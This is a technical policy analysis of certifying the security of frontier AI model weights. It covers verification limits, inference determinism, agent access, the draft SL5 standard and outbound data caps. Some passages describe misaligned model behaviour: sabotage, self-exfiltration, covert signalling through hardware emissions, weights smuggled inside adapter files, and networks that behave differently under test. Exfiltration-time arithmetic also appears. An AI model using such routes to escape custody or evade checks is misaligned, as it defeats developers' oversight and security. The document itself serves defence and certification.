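Researchers largely agree on what verification can do now, but differ somewhat more on what it will be able to do. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that the main methods so far work only on small networks, but predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. GPU memory is one limit, since standard tools keep all their working matrices on a single GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts methods from large-scale training to spread these matrices across several GPUs. More memory will help verify larger networks, but people will still have to specify the conditions P and Q.

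A certificate based on a proof would also depend on the program that produced the proof. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, and the winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such errors. Two researchers made it in two months, mostly by having an AI model write the code. Anyone who relied on such a tool would have to add it to the trusted computing base. The organisers' long-term remedy is to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. That program could be far smaller than the tool.

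### Bounds for one prompt at a time

Some results do apply to larger models. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's reply to a single prompt passes a certain check. The program explores the tree of possible replies, always extending the most likely unfinished one. Suppose the complete replies found so far have a total probability of 0.90 for those that pass and 0.04 for those that fail. The remaining 0.06 is unexplored, so the probability of passing lies between 0.90 and 0.96. This range has no sampling error, and it narrows the longer the program runs.

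Wadhwa and colleagues tried this on five openly available models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, checking for leaked private information, insecure code and toxic language. They also drew sets of prompts in which a hostile instruction surrounded the same request. For every model and task, they found with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of such prompts were "risky", meaning the chance of a passing reply fell below a chosen threshold.

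This weakens any claim that models are too big for rigorous guarantees. But each exact bound covers one prompt out of 10^5,000, and the statistical statement holds only for prompts drawn from the same source. More importantly, both guarantees depend on the check, which Wadhwa and colleagues call an oracle. It can be anything from a search for a forbidden string to another AI model acting as judge. They acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so any guarantee is relative to the chosen oracle.

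### Partial specifications

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) pointed out that verification needs "a precise, mathematical statement of what the system is supposed to do", and raised the question of what that statement would be for a module in a car that tells humans from other objects. Perhaps a developer could instead write a partial specification, which lists conditions that any correct system must meet but that may not be enough to make a system correct. For a language model, these might be that a reply to a certain kind of request is valid computer code, or that a reply never contains a string from a secret list.

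Researchers have proposed several ways of getting such conditions, and each has a weakness as a basis for certification. The most common is to treat recorded examples as the specification and require the network to give the same answer when they change slightly. This covers only inputs close to the examples. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) proposes using patterns of activity inside the network instead, which can cover much larger regions of the input space. But those patterns come from the trained network and its training data, so the specification isn't independent of the product under test. Similarly, if laboratories took the correct output of AES from the vendor's own chip, they would accept errors from a mistyped table entry as correct.

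*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) suggests using a separate network as the specification. For example, a steering network might have to brake whenever a second network recognises a stop sign. Regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply the second network, which would give vendor and tester a valuable common, independent reference. But somebody would still have to decide whether the second network recognises stop signs properly, which is the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

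The sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition show that a formal property can leave out much of the intention behind it. One intention was that a chatbot should recognise when a user asks whether it is human, since recent EU legislation requires it to disclose that it isn't. The researchers took questions of this kind, generated paraphrases, and had a language model turn each one into 30 numbers. They drew a box around the numbers for each question and its paraphrases. The property to prove is that a small network gives every point in the box the right label. A proof of this does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and an unusually phrased question may fall outside every box.

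When a condition is precise enough to prove, enforcing it with a separate program is often easier than proving that the model meets it. If no reply may contain a string from a secret list, an ordinary program can search each reply before it is sent and block any that contains one. The condition then holds whatever the model does, and the tester has only a few hundred lines of code to examine. The filter would miss a secret that the model had translated or encoded, but a proof of the same condition wouldn't rule out those leaks either. A partial specification may therefore be most useful for certification when it describes the components around the model and leaves the model out of the trusted computing base.

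### Known answers for the inference engine

The inference engine, the software and chips that run a model, does have a correct result, because the weights, the code and the prompt determine the numbers it should produce. A laboratory could store some prompts with their expected outputs and check the engine's results against them, as QASM does with its algorithms at power-on. This would catch a damaged weight file, a faulty chip or a cheaper model substituted for the advertised one. It would not test whether the model's answers were good.

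Rounding makes it hard to specify a network's exact output. Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after every step, so the order of an addition can change its result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI. Adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in that order gives about 0.2002, while adding 0.1 and 0.2 first and then −0.1 gives about 0.2012. Each step in a model involves sums with thousands of terms, which a GPU splits into pieces and adds in whatever arrangement is fastest. The arrangement depends on the type of chip and on how many customers' requests the engine is processing in a batch.

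Usually the difference is harmless, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different word. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues review the evidence in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), including an earlier study that ran the same models on a mathematics test under twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. Accuracy varied by up to 9 per cent and the length of replies by up to 9,000 tokens, and models that write out their reasoning diverged on practically every problem. The variation is milder in commercial services. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that when OpenAI's service was queried with fixed random seeds, its replies differed at a small number of positions.

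A test that requires outputs to match exactly will fail working engines, while one that tolerates small differences may miss a small fault. AES testing avoids this problem because any difference from the specified output is an error.

Engineers have made good progress on fixing the order of additions. One approach uses "batch-invariant" kernels, low-level GPU programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests share a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that these kernels make matrix multiplication about 20 per cent slower and that two popular inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted them. The paper's own system, also called LLM-42, generates text quickly without fixing the order, checks it against a fixed-order calculation, and rolls back if the two disagree. Both methods give repeatable results only when run on the same type of chip.

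Cooper and colleagues go further and fix the order across types of chip. They ran seven test multiplications on three generations of Nvidia GPUs, and every output matched to the last bit. With the best earlier method, none of the seven matched on all three. Their system was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as that method. It covers the layers that do most of the arithmetic but leaves out attention and a few other operations, whose results could still differ between chips.

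Another option is to replace the rounded numbers with integers, which give the same sum in any order. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkGPT, which does this and attaches a short cryptographic proof that the engine did the calculation correctly. The proof takes just under 25 seconds to produce for GPT-2, and the system doesn't yet handle long replies, so it is far from practical use with a frontier model.

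A certificate could avoid much of the trouble by naming the chip, the software version and the kernels. FIPS 140-3 certificates are already this specific about hardware and firmware. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking inference providers, explains that if all of these are fixed and the kernels are deterministic, a verifier can rerun a request once and check for an exact match. It also warns that real services mix several types of GPU and software. Every hidden input has to be fixed too. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's standard prompt included the current date, so tests that ran past midnight gave different results.

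A tester can check an AES module on new inputs by computing the correct outputs from the public standard. Doing the same for a secret model would require its weights, which the boundary is supposed to contain. One solution is to test the engine with a dummy model that has the same architecture but random weights. The engine performs the same operations on any weights, so this test should reveal arithmetic faults without releasing the real weights.

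Repeatable arithmetic also matters for the proofs discussed earlier, because most verifiers assume either exact arithmetic or one order of rounding. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the additions and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. A saboteur could in principle use the same technique to make a model behave well on a laboratory's machines and badly on the developer's.

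### A model that can act

Treating the weights as data works well while the model only turns prompts into text. But developers now connect models to tools. A surrounding program reads the model's output, carries out any commands it contains, and passes the results back to the model. The weights are still a file that could be stolen, but the running model is now also a user of the computers that hold the file. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on expert interviews, lists among the new risks "AI agents themselves acting against the systems and infrastructure they operate within".

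A model in a plain chatbot has about as little freedom as users had in the query-only system that Anderson's panel was willing to consider. If it can also write and run code, it has the freedom of the hostile programmer the panel worried about.

The panel's reference monitor is still a good answer if the model is treated as the hostile user and kept outside the trusted computing base. The services table needs new rows, such as "read a file", "run a program" and "contact an outside address", and the model becomes one of the roles. The correct result of each request is either permission or refusal. A program that the model writes might do anything, but the tester only needs to know what the program can reach. If it runs on a separate machine that is supposed to have no route to the weights, a human attacker can take the model's place during the test and look for a route.

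This also makes formal proof more promising. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked formal verification of security properties ninth among their top priorities, with unauthorised removal of data as an example of what to prevent. The checking mechanism is a small, ordinary program with a written access policy. That policy provides a specification, which the model lacks, for proving that the mechanism never grants a forbidden request.

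The approach fails when the model's job requires the access that the boundary is meant to deny. A developer may want an agent to debug the inference engine, manage the training cluster or rewrite the checking mechanism. Such an agent is authorized to read decrypted weights or change the rules that protect them. The security claim then depends on how the model behaves, and a certificate would require filling in the two entries left empty in the services table.

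Developers face the same problem with human administrators, and deal with it through vetting, legal penalties and rules that require two people to approve a sensitive action. Legal penalties do not apply to a model, and vetting it would mean testing its behaviour, with the difficulties described above. Two-party approval can still work, but only if the second party is a person or a substantially different system. Two copies of one model have the same weights, so a prompt that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. A custody certificate would therefore have to state which jobs models may do inside the boundary, and it could not safely allow them to maintain the boundary without human approval.

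## Where the boundary around weights and training compute can be drawn

A custody certificate must define a boundary that encloses the decrypted weights. Crypto4A could draw this boundary around a metal box because everything QASM does happens inside that box. A frontier training run doesn't fit in a single box, so a developer has to choose from at least six possible boundaries, and the choice determines what a tester has to check.

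### Six candidate lines

| Line | What it keeps in | What the claim depends on | Crossings to describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Part of a model, in the processor and its attached memory | The chip's design, manufacture and firmware | A few kinds of connection, the same on every chip |
| Server | A larger part, on several chips | Also the ordinary processor and the software in its protected part | Network, storage and management ports |
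| Rack | Often a complete running copy of a model | Also the switches inside the rack | Links to other racks, storage and management systems |
| Isolated network | Every machine that trains or runs the model, with its storage | Also the administrators, job scheduler and code-approval process | Code and data coming in, outputs going out, portable drives, repairs |
| Building | The same machines, their radio emissions and the people near them | Also the builders, the guards and everyone with a pass | Doors, ducts, cables, deliveries and discarded parts |
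| Whole organisation | Also the know-how in documents and people's heads | All staff and contractors | Every conversation, laptop and resignation |

If the boundary is drawn around each chip, the security claim depends on very little, but all traffic between chips crosses the boundary and needs encryption. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a chip with 200 gigabytes of memory holds a tenth of it, and the chips that share the model have to exchange intermediate results constantly.

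A boundary around the server has to join the CPU and the GPU. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes how the protected part of the CPU encrypts the weights and sends them over the internal connection to the GPU, which decrypts them in a region of its memory that the host's operating system can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write in their paper on confidential inference that the protected part needs full access to the weights, the inputs and the outputs.

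Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) explain in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft published by NIST, that this controller can install firmware, change how the machine starts, and work independently of the main operating system. The controller is inside the server's case but connects to an outside network, so a boundary drawn around the server has a connection through it that is easy to overlook.

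Drawing the boundary around a whole rack is becoming more realistic. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's Rubin generation extends encryption to the whole rack, though the security claims have not yet been proven in production. Training still needs many racks, and the networks that connect them are a weak point. SecurityWeek, reporting an analysis by Lava Labs, describes these networks as often unencrypted, poorly monitored and highly privileged.

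An isolated network is the smallest boundary that can contain a whole training run without weights crossing it. Its disadvantage is a large trusted computing base, which includes tens of thousands of chips and the software that manages them. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists the main network, the management network and covert channels as routes out for stolen weights, so a certificate that described only the main network would be incomplete.

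Guo and Tomlinson also draw the boundary around the computing environment. They divide it into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management, and leave the building, its power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort. This keeps the document manageable, but a certificate with the same scope wouldn't cover attacks such as reading secrets from the power supply or stealing a drive from the building.

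Only the outermost boundary, drawn around the whole organisation, could contain algorithmic secrets. Such a secret can be a couple of lines of code, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated leaks through people and poor procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The study lists 44 ways to obtain these secrets, including casual conversations and conference talks. Because nobody could list every way information can cross a company's boundary, a certificate modelled on FIPS 140-3 would suit an organisation poorly, though auditing one is still sensible.

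The boundaries can be nested. A developer can encrypt traffic between chips, isolate the network that connects them, and put that network in a guarded building. A certificate would still have to state which of these boundaries it covers.

### Where existing standards fall short

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), examines how well the most widely used data centre security standards fit a single-owner data centre that trains frontier models. These standards include general US government catalogues such as NIST SP 800-53, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the SOC 2 audit scheme. The paper concludes that they work well in the settings they were written for, but that none was designed for AI training.

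The biggest mismatch between the standards and training clusters is in where traffic flows. Ordinary data centres check traffic at the perimeter, where requests come in and answers go out, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between machines inside it. The chips often use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine write straight into another's memory without going through the second machine's operating system. FAI found that the networks between AI chips lack the inspection points that the standards assume. Operators may therefore have nowhere to carry out a requirement to "monitor internal traffic".

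The management network is another gap, because an intruder who controls it can spread across the cluster. Firmware is also a gap, because every chip, network card and switch runs it. Few suppliers make the specialised parts, so a buyer who is dissatisfied with one supplier's security may have no alternative.

The standards also fit checkpoints poorly, because ordinary backup policies are designed only to keep files from being lost. FAI wants operators to treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system.

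Detecting an intruder is harder than usual because monitoring tools may not keep up with the traffic. Responding is also more expensive, because removing machines from a training cluster may stop a run that occupies thousands of others, while an office can disconnect a suspicious laptop at little cost. Commercial standards rarely require enough protection against emanations, the radio and electrical signals that running equipment gives off.

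FAI recommends using an overlay until a dedicated standard exists. An overlay adds or changes requirements in an established catalogue to suit a particular kind of system. This seems a reasonable way to start, since most of what a training site needs, such as passwords, locks and background checks, is the same as elsewhere. But an overlay can't create an inspection point in a network that has none, so somebody has to either build one or draw the boundary where certification doesn't require one.

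Guo and Tomlinson also found no established standard for AI data centre security. Their draft, which was open for comment until 25 September 2026, analyses threats and suggests remedies as groundwork for guidelines that NIST has not yet written.

### The draft SL5 standard

The most detailed answer so far is version 0.1 of the SL5 standard, from March 2026. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology that started in March 2025. Participants include former government officials, chip providers, data centre operators and security staff from AI companies. The Task Force thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, among others, though the draft notes that this doesn't imply they endorse all of it. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group's description of itself, the aim is for a US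 developer to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

Because of that timetable, the draft by Thiergart and colleagues covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It is meant for an AI company close to fully automating its own research. Such a company would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, which makes a network with no outside connections more plausible.

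The SL5 draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of "controls", many of which have blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, control SC-29 requires diverse technologies for certain components but leaves the components blank. The draft fills in "inline network encryptors" and requires at least two in series, from different manufacturers, on every link between sites. A flaw in one product then doesn't expose the traffic unless the other shares it. An assessor who knows SP 800-53 has to learn only how the draft differs from it.

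The main structure is a network within a network. The outer SL5 Network has no connection to the internet or the company's ordinary systems. The draft calls it air-gapped, but it can span several data centres and offices joined by encrypted links. Inside it are the Weight Enclaves, which hold "covered models", the models that the company has designated as needing SL5 protection. Every system that reads the weights directly belongs in an enclave, including the systems for training, fine-tuning and running the model.

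Each enclave must fit in one facility. A company may have several, but may not connect them directly by network, and hardware limits how fast data can leave each one. The company must move larger amounts of data on encrypted drives. The draft also calls the enclaves air-gapped, although they accept new code and exchange requests and replies with the outer network. A certificate would need to list these connections, because many readers would take "air-gapped" to mean there were none.

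Only tested and cryptographically signed programs may run in an enclave, and nobody may use an interactive coding environment there. The outer network allows experiments with code that hasn't had a full human review.

Suppose a covered model running in the enclave proposes an experiment. The model sends a program to the outer network, which executes it on a confined machine with few privileges and returns the results. If the program is malicious, it at least starts on a machine that has no copy of the weights.

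New data from outside first goes to a physically separate staging area, where automated tools look for poisoned training examples and other hostile content. People review at least a sample of what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no known detector is good enough against a sophisticated attacker, so the boundary is hard to secure at this point.

### Walls and emanations

The draft uses two terms from government practice. A Red Zone is an area that may hold protected information, and a Black Zone is an area with no network path to such information. Both can be in the same building. All SL5 Network equipment, including terminals in a remote office, must be in Red Zones.

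Red Zones follow the ICD 705 rules for secure rooms. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no gaps around pipes or cables. Windows are banned unless a safety code requires them. Entrances have two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind an authorised person. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is accessible outside locked containers, and within fifteen minutes if it is in approved containers.

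The rules also call for soundproofing, which does little to prevent the theft of weights because terabytes of data are too much to read aloud. It does protect know-how, and it could protect a 256-bit decryption key, which takes only 64 characters to write down. Thiergart and colleagues let a company apply a subset of ICD 705 depending on whether it worries only about stolen weights and keys or also about sabotage and stolen ideas. Companies could therefore claim to follow the rules at two sites with quite different walls, so a certificate should name the subset.

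The measures against emanations go by the code name TEMPEST. Red Zones need radio shielding and power supplies conditioned to hide changes in consumption, and may contain no wireless devices. Racks that process covered models need their own shielding. Citing a specification from the US National Security Agency, the draft sets the rack shielding at 100 decibels from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, which leaves one ten-billionth of a signal's power.

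An unusual reason for shielding individual racks is that, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest, an advanced model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages. A tester can measure shielding without judging how likely this is, because the same metal blocks both accidental and deliberate signals.

The draft requires cables carrying traffic from a Weight Enclave out of the Red Zone to run in hardened, alarmed conduit, even if the traffic is encrypted. The usual rules for secure rooms require this only for unencrypted traffic. Elsewhere the draft describes such conduit as a measure for nearby connections, so it's unclear what should protect enclave traffic between cities.

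### What the draft leaves for later

Version 0.1 contains no measures specifically against misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Thiergart and colleagues treat models that sabotage research or copy themselves out as a distinct insider threat, and expect defences against foreign states to also protect against much of this threat. That is plausible for walls and network limits, but less so when a model's job requires it to change the defences. A later version will probably address the threat more directly.

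The draft also postpones its mapping to Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information. The complete standard will build on that level, so version 0.1 doesn't list everything an SL5 site needs. For instance, none of its controls specifically addresses management networks, one of FAI's main gaps, though the underlying SP 800-53 controls may partly cover them.

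The draft leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, how fast data may leave it, and whether the racks need the full 100 decibels. It also leaves open how far separate Red Zones may share power, cooling and fire suppression. According to the draft, ICD 705 may need additions for AI data centres, and work on these seems to have begun. The agenda of a workshop that NIST (2026) held in July lists a talk by Luis Cosio, one of the draft's authors, on "AI705", an overlay on ICD 705.

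### Things that are hard to place

Training produces several files besides the weights. After each batch of data, the software computes a gradient, which has one number for each weight, indicating how to change it. In the simplest method, the new weight is the old weight minus a small multiple of its number in the gradient. A thief with an old checkpoint and all the later gradients could therefore calculate the current weights without copying them again.

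Most training software also keeps an optimiser state, which typically includes two running averages per weight. These averages alone don't reveal the model, but they let a thief who has the weights continue training smoothly. Many systems also store a more precise copy of the weights with the averages, and anyone who takes that copy has the model. Both the optimiser state and the copy belong inside the boundary, although the draft's definition of a covered model doesn't mention them. The definition also depends on what a model can do, so a half-trained model may not yet qualify. If the finished model is likely to need protection, the developer has to start the run inside the boundary, because nobody can recall a copy made early in the run.

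Fine-tuning adapters are much smaller than the weights they modify. A developer can freeze the model's weights and train two thin tables of numbers whose product is added to a large table of weights. A large table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns contains 100 million numbers, while an adapter of width 16 for that table contains 320,000. The adapter is nearly useless to someone who lacks the original model, but a malicious program could fill an "adapter" file with copied weights and repeat this until it had exported the whole model. It is therefore safer to keep adapters inside the boundary and treat each export as an exception.

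A smaller model trained on a protected model's outputs contains none of the original file but may have much of the original's ability. Developers train such models to make cheaper products, and outsiders do it to copy a competitor. Guo and Tomlinson list the second practice, known as a distillation attack, among the threats to AI data centres. The SL5 draft lets lower-risk models operate outside the enclaves, and the company decides which models those are. Deciding whether the smaller model needs protection therefore requires judging its capabilities, which custody rules can't do. A certificate could at least require the developer to record each such decision.

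Researchers who study how a model works internally need to read its weights and record its intermediate results. The draft puts this work in the enclave, where interactive coding is banned. The ban makes the work awkward because it is exploratory. A scientist looks at one result, writes a few lines of code to check a hunch, and looks again. If every few lines must be tested and signed, the work will become very slow. Researchers could develop their tools on less sensitive models in the outer network and bring only finished tools inside, but they would still miss anything that appears only in the strongest models until they had an approved tool to find it.

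Reinforcement learning causes a problem at another crossing. During this training, the model attempts tasks in simulated environments, and software rewards it for success. Some environments use live services, such as a search engine or a public library of software packages. The SL5 Network can't reach these, so the developer has to bring in copies through the staging area. This works well for software packages, which change slowly, but less well for a search engine, and not at all for tasks that depend on today's news or other people's replies. The developer can drop such tasks or train on them outside the network with a model it is willing to expose.

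Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" among the customers who use a model, the company that owns it and the cloud partner that operates the data centre, each of whom needs protection from the others. The operator's technicians can stay outside a boundary drawn around the chips, but a boundary drawn around the building includes them. Under the SL5 draft, anyone without the highest internal clearance, vendors included, needs a constant escort in a Red Zone. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware at the largest sites fails daily and sometimes hourly, so technicians without that clearance would often need escorts.

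The problem grows when a developer uses several partners. Jang writes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic trains and runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, each with its own security design. Weights copied to all three are only as secure as the weakest design, so a certificate for one partner's site, though accurate, would give little assurance that the weights are secure.

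### Training spread over several sites

Developers have begun to train single models across several data centres because a single site may not have enough power. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which connects its sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables. The sites must keep exchanging gradients so that they all train the same model.

In the simplest arrangement, the gradients contain as many numbers as the weights. For a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per number, one exchange sends 2 terabytes in each direction. If the sites exchange gradients every ten seconds, the link has to carry 1.6 terabits per second each way. A thief who could send weights over the same link could move the whole model to the other end in ten seconds.

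Exchanging gradients less often allows a slower link, which slows theft of the model in proportion. At one exchange every hundred steps, copying the model would take about 17 minutes. Compressing the gradients slows theft further, if the training method works with compressed gradients. But no outbound limit can allow frequent full exchanges and also stop theft, because the permitted traffic is as large as the model.

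The developer could draw one boundary around all the sites and treat the cable between them as exposed to attackers, with encryptors at both ends. Thiergart and colleagues rule this out for now because they aren't sure that even several encryptors in a row can protect a long-distance link against the most capable states. They have asked for evidence either way. If they are too cautious, the single-facility rule will have deprived the developer of a great deal of computing power.

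The draft's alternative is to carry encrypted drives between sites. As a speculative example, it suggests a form of reinforcement learning that exchanges gradients once a day. Two terabytes fit on one ordinary drive, so transport would be easy. Training would be harder, because at ten seconds per step each site would take 8,640 steps between exchanges, and the sites' copies of the model could diverge. The draft acknowledges that spreading training over several sites may be infeasible under this rule.

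### Why inference is easier to enclose

Inference, the use of a finished model to produce answers, only reads the weights, so an inference site can check its copy against a known fingerprint each time it loads the model. Training rewrites the weights at every step, so nobody knows the right fingerprint in advance, and the only complete check would be to repeat the run. Faulty chips make checking harder, because some produce wrong results without an error message. Guo and Tomlinson warn that such silent corruption can affect training, and its effects on the weights may be hard to tell from subtle sabotage.

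Frequent hardware failures force a training site to keep saving checkpoints, and each one is another copy of the weights to guard. A failed server at an inference site is less of a problem because the operator can reload the same weights file elsewhere.

An inference site can also run the same program for months, long enough for a laboratory to examine it, whereas researchers constantly change training code to try new methods. The signing rule in the SL5 draft keeps out unapproved code, but the quality of the approval depends on how much time reviewers have for each change.

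Inference and training also differ in the amount of data they handle. A user's question and the answer are usually a few kilobytes of text, whereas a training site takes in huge datasets and may have to exchange gradients with other sites. One disadvantage of inference is that a public service accepts requests from strangers, some of them hostile, while a training cluster can refuse all outside requests.

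RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities used only for inference, with fixed software, one-way data links and tightly restricted physical access. It argues that developers could build them today with proven technology. No comparable design exists for training. A developer may therefore be able to certify an inference site years before the cluster that trained the model, and until both are certified, a thief can target the training cluster instead.

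## Limiting what leaves through the permitted outputs

Even a perfectly guarded inference site has to send out answers, and an intruder who controls the server that generates them can hide stolen data in them. The developer can't block this channel without ending the service, so a custody certificate can at best state how much data could leave through it.

### Confinement and non-interference

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program doesn't pass the data to its owner. Even without access to files and networks, the program could encode the data in the amount charged, because its owner gets a copy of the bill. It could also vary how heavily it loads the machine, which other programs can notice. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel and the load a covert channel,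 one that nobody meant to carry information. His remedy was to let the customer dictate what goes out on both. That works for a bill, but a model's owner can't dictate replies in advance, because producing them is the model's job.

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives a strict definition of a system without leaks, called non-interference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second can see. For model weights, non-interference would mean that any two weight files give the same reply to every prompt. Customers would then learn nothing about the weights, but the model would be useless, because training improves replies by changing the weights.

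QASM, the key-storage device described earlier, breaks the rule too, because a ciphertext depends on the key that produced it. Its users accept this because decades of public attempts have found no practical way to recover the key from AES ciphertexts. Nobody designed language models to hide their weights, so there is no comparable reason to be confident that the weights can't be recovered from the models' outputs.

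Non-interference is still a reasonable requirement for every output except the replies. A tester could load two dummy models of the same size and check that the status messages, error codes and logs are the same for both.

A certificate can limit how much information the replies carry. If a thief receives b bits in total, those bits can take at most 2^b different values, so they can single out at most 2^b different weight files. If the file consists of n random bits, the chance of reconstructing it is at most 2^b/2^n. A thief who is 100 bits short has to guess the missing bits, with a 1 in 2^100 chance of success. This bound holds however the thief encodes the data, but it does not cover what the replies mean.

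### The outbound cap

An outbound cap is a hardware-enforced limit on how much data can cross the boundary per unit of time. It gives a minimum time for copying the weights:

time = size of weights / permitted rate

A terabyte is 10^12 bytes, so at 1 MB/s the copy takes a million seconds, or about 12 days. At 10 kB/s it takes about three years. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the thief gets the entire permitted flow.

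A laboratory can test a cap on outgoing data without a model by replacing the model's server with a machine that sends random data as fast as possible, then measuring how much arrives outside. The tester also has to confirm that there is no other exit, and find out who can change the setting and whether a restart resets the count. The averaging period matters too, because a cap of 10 kB/s averaged over a day would let 864 MB out in a single burst.

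The cap also limits honest customers, because their responses leave through the same channel. With a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, each token takes about 2 bytes, so a service that produces a million tokens a second sends out about 2 MB/s, twice the 1 MB/s cap. A cap high enough for this service would let a thief copy a terabyte in under six days.

A cap of 10 kB/s allows 5,000 tokens a second. That is enough for about 100 AI agents each writing 50 tokens a second, which might suit a small research group but not a public service.

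### What shortens the time

The size in the formula should be that of the smallest file from which a thief could rebuild a useful model, which may be much smaller than the file on the developer's disks. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that thieves could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100, because they can accept a slow and expensive recovery. The table applies both factors to a terabyte.

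| Cap | Uncompressed | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB/s | 12 days | 17 hours | 3 hours |
| 100 kB/s | 116 days | 7 days | 28 hours |
| 10 kB/s | 3 years | 72 days | 12 days |
| 1 kB/s | 32 years | 2 years | 116 days |

The 16-fold figure comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, which lost 1.6 per cent of its accuracy on a standard test. The higher figures rest on less direct evidence. Developers also often run models in a form already two to four times smaller than the original, which a thief could compress less further. Still, dividing the raw file size by the cap would give a misleading answer, so a cautious certificate should state how much compression it allows for.

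Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. This is plausible if a thief starts with nothing, since a network missing half its layers doesn't work, but less plausible if the thief already has an earlier version and needs only the changes.

A cap barely protects small secrets. At 10 kB/s, a 256-bit key leaves in about three milliseconds. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes an attacker who copies an encrypted backup from a less guarded system and then has to smuggle out only the key. The same would apply to an encrypted drive stolen in transit between sites. The cap therefore works only if the keys are stored in hardware that never releases them and the certificate covers that hardware too.

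Caps on separate exits add up. If each of 100 servers has a 10 kB/s cap and an intruder controls them all, the combined rate is 1 MB/s, and copying out the weights takes 12 days instead of three years. A certificate should therefore state the total cap for all exits, including those at any other site that holds the same model.

### Caps in the SL5 draft and at Anthropic

Control SC-7(10) of the draft SL5 standard, "Prevent Exfiltration", limits the data leaving the Weight Enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues want this limit to hold even if every detector fails, and they require monitoring for hidden messages and unusual traffic in addition to it. The control also requires exfiltration tests, but the organisation decides how often to run them.

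SC-7(10) assumes that the protected models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". Where they aren't, it requires alternative controls but doesn't specify them. The size comparison needs a time period, because the total output grows over time. A site that steadily sends out 10 kB/s will have sent about a terabyte after three years. An assessor would have to determine how long the model needs protection and compare its compressed size with the site's total output over that time. The draft considers attackers who are prepared to work for years, though a three-year-old model may no longer be worth stealing.

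Thiergart and colleagues suggest making a low cap easier to work under by keeping systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave and sending out less. The enclave could remove a model's written reasoning from its replies, or combine many results into one. It could also release only a high-level plan for an experiment and leave the details to less capable models outside. If nine tenths of what the agents write is reasoning, removing it lets the 10 kB/s cap support 1,000 agents instead of 100.

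At least one developer has introduced limits of this kind. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 new security measures and describes them as more experimental than the rest. Anthropic gave no figure for the limit. It expected that "over time" the rates would become low enough to make theft before detection very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet. The measures as a whole were aimed at criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, and left state attackers and sophisticated insiders out of scope. Setting the limits had the immediate benefit of forcing the company to find out where its data was flowing.

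Anthropic has since moved to a third version of its safety policy, and its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists preventing the theft of its models as a goal. It is unclear how tight the limits are now.

Unlike the SL5 draft's aim, Anthropic's relies on somebody noticing the theft. If the security team needs 30 days to discover an intruder, the cap for a one-terabyte file must be below about 390 kB/s, or 24 kB/s if the thief can compress the file 16-fold. A laboratory can measure the cap, but the 30 days is an estimate that depends on how people and unknown attackers behave.

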